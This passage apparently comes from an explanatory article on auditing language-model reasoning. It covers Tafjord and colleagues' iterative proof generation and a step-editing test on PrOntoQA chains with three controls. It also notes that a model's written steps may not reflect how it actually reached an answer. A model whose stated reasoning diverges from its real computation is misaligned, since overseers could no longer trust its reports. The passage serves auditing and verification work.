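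Tafjord and colleagues trained the model on partly completed derivations. A theory with three conclusions gives four training examples, which include none of the conclusions, the first, the first two, and all three. When all three are included, the correct output is "None". The conclusions are added in random order, except that each comes after the ones it depends on. For the theory about Bob, the model learns to write "Bob is rough" before "Bob is green".

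The iterative version's answer depends on which conclusions the model has written. If the question is a positive statement, such as "Bob is green", and is not among the given facts, the program can answer "True" only after the model has written it as a conclusion. Under the closed-world assumption, the program also answers "True" to a negated statement, such as "Bob is not kind", if the model never writes "Bob is kind". The model that writes a whole proof at once has no such constraint. The iterative version also did much better on proofs deeper than those in its training data, under both the closed-world and open-world assumptions. Under the open-world assumption, it proved 86.4% of the five-inference questions, compared with 35.1% for the model that writes a whole proof at once.

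The method takes more computation because it derives everything it can, whether or not the question needs it. A theory in the D5 set has 9.8 derivable facts on average, so the model runs about eleven times instead of once. Each conclusion also lengthens the input, which was limited to 512 tokens by default. The all-at-once model also got slightly more proofs right when it was trained on the full range of depths, 97.2% against 95.4% in the closed-world version.

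The guarantee covers the links between steps but not how the model reaches the conclusion within a step. The model could write "Bob is green" because of a surface cue and then cite the right rule. An auditor can investigate this possibility by editing the facts or rules and checking whether the conclusion changes.

### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

For an ordinary chain of thought, an auditor needs to score the steps and also test whether the answer depends on them. PrOntoQA's problems suit this test well because the context already contains a rule that leads to the opposite answer. In the problem about Alex, dumpuses are not hot and yumpuses are hot. The auditor can take a correct chain, replace "Alex is a dumpus" with "Alex is a yumpus", remove everything after it, and let the model continue.

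| What the model does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Concludes that Alex is hot and answers "True" | The answer followed the written step. |
| Points out the error and answers "False" | The model took the step into account but rejected it. The original answer may or may not have depended on it. |
| Answers "False" without mentioning the change | The answer probably came from the premises or earlier steps. |

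The altered step should be one that every proof needs, and it should come before the conclusion so that the model can't copy a final line. The auditor needs three controls. The first continues the original chain unchanged, since a model may give different answers on different attempts. The second rewords the step without changing its meaning, and the third alters a sentence that the proof doesn't use. If the answer changes much more often after the real edit than in the controls, the answer depends on that step.

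Changing a written step still tests only the effect of the text. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) distinguishes a written step from the computation behind it. A model might work out that Alex is not hot while writing an earlier sentence and keep using that result after the auditor changes the text.

The auditor must also be able to insert text into the model's chain. Anyone can do this with an open model, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains, so an outside auditor would need their cooperation.
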